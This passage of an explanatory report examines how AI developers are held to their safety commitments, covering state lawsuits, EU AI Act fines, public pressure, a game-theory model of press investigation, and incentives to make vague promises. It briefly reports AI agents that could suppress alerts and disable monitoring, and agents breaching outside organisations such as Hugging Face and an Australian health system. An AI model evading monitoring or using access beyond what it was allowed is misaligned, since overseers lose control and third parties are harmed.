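At least eight states are suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. In October, the company responded to those lawsuits by saying it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it. That may address the main complaint, but not the one about testing time.

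### Fines in the European Union

The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model far more than California can. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the AI Act deliberately or through negligence. A breach of the company's own framework is not enough, although a company that signed the code of practice and then ignored its framework would struggle to show that it had met the Act's duties. The Commission considers the company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine.

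The Commission can also fine a company that doesn't properly answer a formal request for information or refuses access to a model. Such penalties for failing to answer are the only sanctions that Lindberg considered part of accountability. Bonta, by contrast, had to start a lawsuit when he thought OpenAI's answers were inadequate.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. No fine had become public by mid-November, three months after the Commission's powers took effect.

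### Costs without a court

Most of the pressure on developers so far has come from people with no legal power over them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google said it was keeping the commitments. The parliamentarians could not make Google explain further, and the report had been public for months by then.

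Staff can do more damage by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term safety, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost him to a competitor. The threat of leaving for a competitor weakens if every developer makes similar compromises, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to pause.

Customers are the least likely to punish a broken safety commitment, because it mostly endangers other people. Hugging Face and the Australians whose health system OpenAI's agent entered were harmed, but not as users of ChatGPT. A company can be happy with the coding model it buys while related models attack people elsewhere.

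*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to study whether press criticism can restrain developers. The model has four groups: developers, regulators, users, and commentators such as journalists. Developers choose whether to build safe or unsafe AI, and safe AI costs more. Regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, at a cost. Users either follow commentators' advice on whether to adopt the product or never adopt it. Commentators either pay to investigate and learn the truth, or make recommendations without checking and are sometimes wrong. Members of each group tend to copy those who are doing better.

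A commentator who investigates earns the reputational benefit of being right, minus the cost of investigating. One who doesn't investigate earns that benefit only some of the time and loses reputation the rest. If all users follow the advice, investigating therefore pays when:

cost of investigating < chance that an unchecked recommendation is wrong × (benefit of being right + loss from being wrong)

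If only half the users follow the advice, the right-hand side halves. In the numerical runs, the chance of error is 0.5 and the loss from being wrong is 1. If the benefit of being right is 5, investigating is worthwhile if its cost is below 3. That holds in the low-cost runs, where the cost is 0.5, but not in the high-cost runs, where it is 5.

The commentators' choice then determines the developers'. In the same runs, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product, pays 0.5 for safety, and pays a fine of 1.5 if an effective regulator catches it. The paper's formulas give these average earnings when users follow the commentators' advice:

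| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentators don't investigate, regulator doesn't enforce | 1.5 | 2 |
| Commentators don't investigate, regulator enforces | 1.5 | 1.25 |

In this model, an unsafe developer loses all its customers when commentators investigate, so the researchers conclude that formal regulation becomes unnecessary. Without investigation, being unsafe is profitable unless a regulator enforces the rules. But the regulator earns so little from catching offenders that enforcement soon stops being worth the cost.

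The researchers also look at commentators who investigate regulators instead of developers. A good outcome then also requires the fine to exceed the cost of safety and enforcement to be worthwhile for the regulator.

The model shows why the cost of investigating matters, but its assumptions favour the press. Investigation always uncovers the truth, and users who follow the advice refuse unsafe products even though most of the danger may fall on other people. Developers in the model also cannot make investigation more expensive or redact the results, as Anthropic did with METR's review. A precise framework lowers the cost of investigating because a journalist can compare it with what happened, while a vague one raises it. The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in single-round games, but this is weak evidence of how real journalists behave.

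### Do penalties reward companies that promise less?

If a company can be punished only for breaking its published promises, it is safest making few promises and wording them loosely. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 basically asks a company to choose its own safety plan, change it as needed and be honest about it. He meant that compliance should be easy, but a company can make it even easier by choosing a weaker plan.

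The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is some evidence for this. OpenAI's defence relied on the ambiguity of a sentence in its own framework, and lawyers drafting the next framework will have noticed. Candid reports can be risky too. The Associated Press notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta would have had less to cite if OpenAI had not disclosed this. The Australian committee had this problem in mind when it proposed that regulators should not base penalties on companies' compulsory incident reports.

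The evidence that penalties have caused companies to retreat from their commitments is weak. Most of the changes Zhu found to existing commitments loosened them, but companies also added new ones, and Anthropic was already softening its pledge to pause in 2024, before SB 53 existed. A maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to rewrite a policy, though the prospect of a long lawsuit gives it more.

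A company that promises nothing can still face legal action. Bonta's nuisance claim would survive even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety, because it depends on the danger to the public. The more the law punishes dangerous conduct directly, the less a company gains by keeping its promises vague. But a nuisance claim usually comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a broken promise to test a model can be discovered before anyone is hurt.

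Legislators could also set a minimum that companies can't rewrite, as OpenAI itself has asked them to do. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. OpenAI would presumably be doing this anyway after July, and a legal duty would require its competitors to do it too. That reason is self-interested but also good, since Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its competitors had made no equivalent promise.

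Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make as it puts the Act into practice. Fixed tests go out of date, but the state can avoid much of this problem by specifying what developers must report rather than which tests they must run. It could, for example, require every developer to state how long each test ran and who could delay a release. Some companies would then do the minimum, but readers could at least check it.

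Penalties for omission would close another gap. SB 53 punishes a developer that fails to publish a required document, but not one that leaves out an important fact the Act doesn't list. Deception law already covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they omit. If readers of Tamarind's system card would naturally take its score to reflect a thorough test, omitting the one-hour limit might qualify. But if Tamarind had not mentioned cyberattacks at all, there would be no half-truth to punish. A penalty for omission therefore works best alongside a list of required disclosures, so that Tamarind couldn't escape the penalty by saying nothing about cyberattacks.
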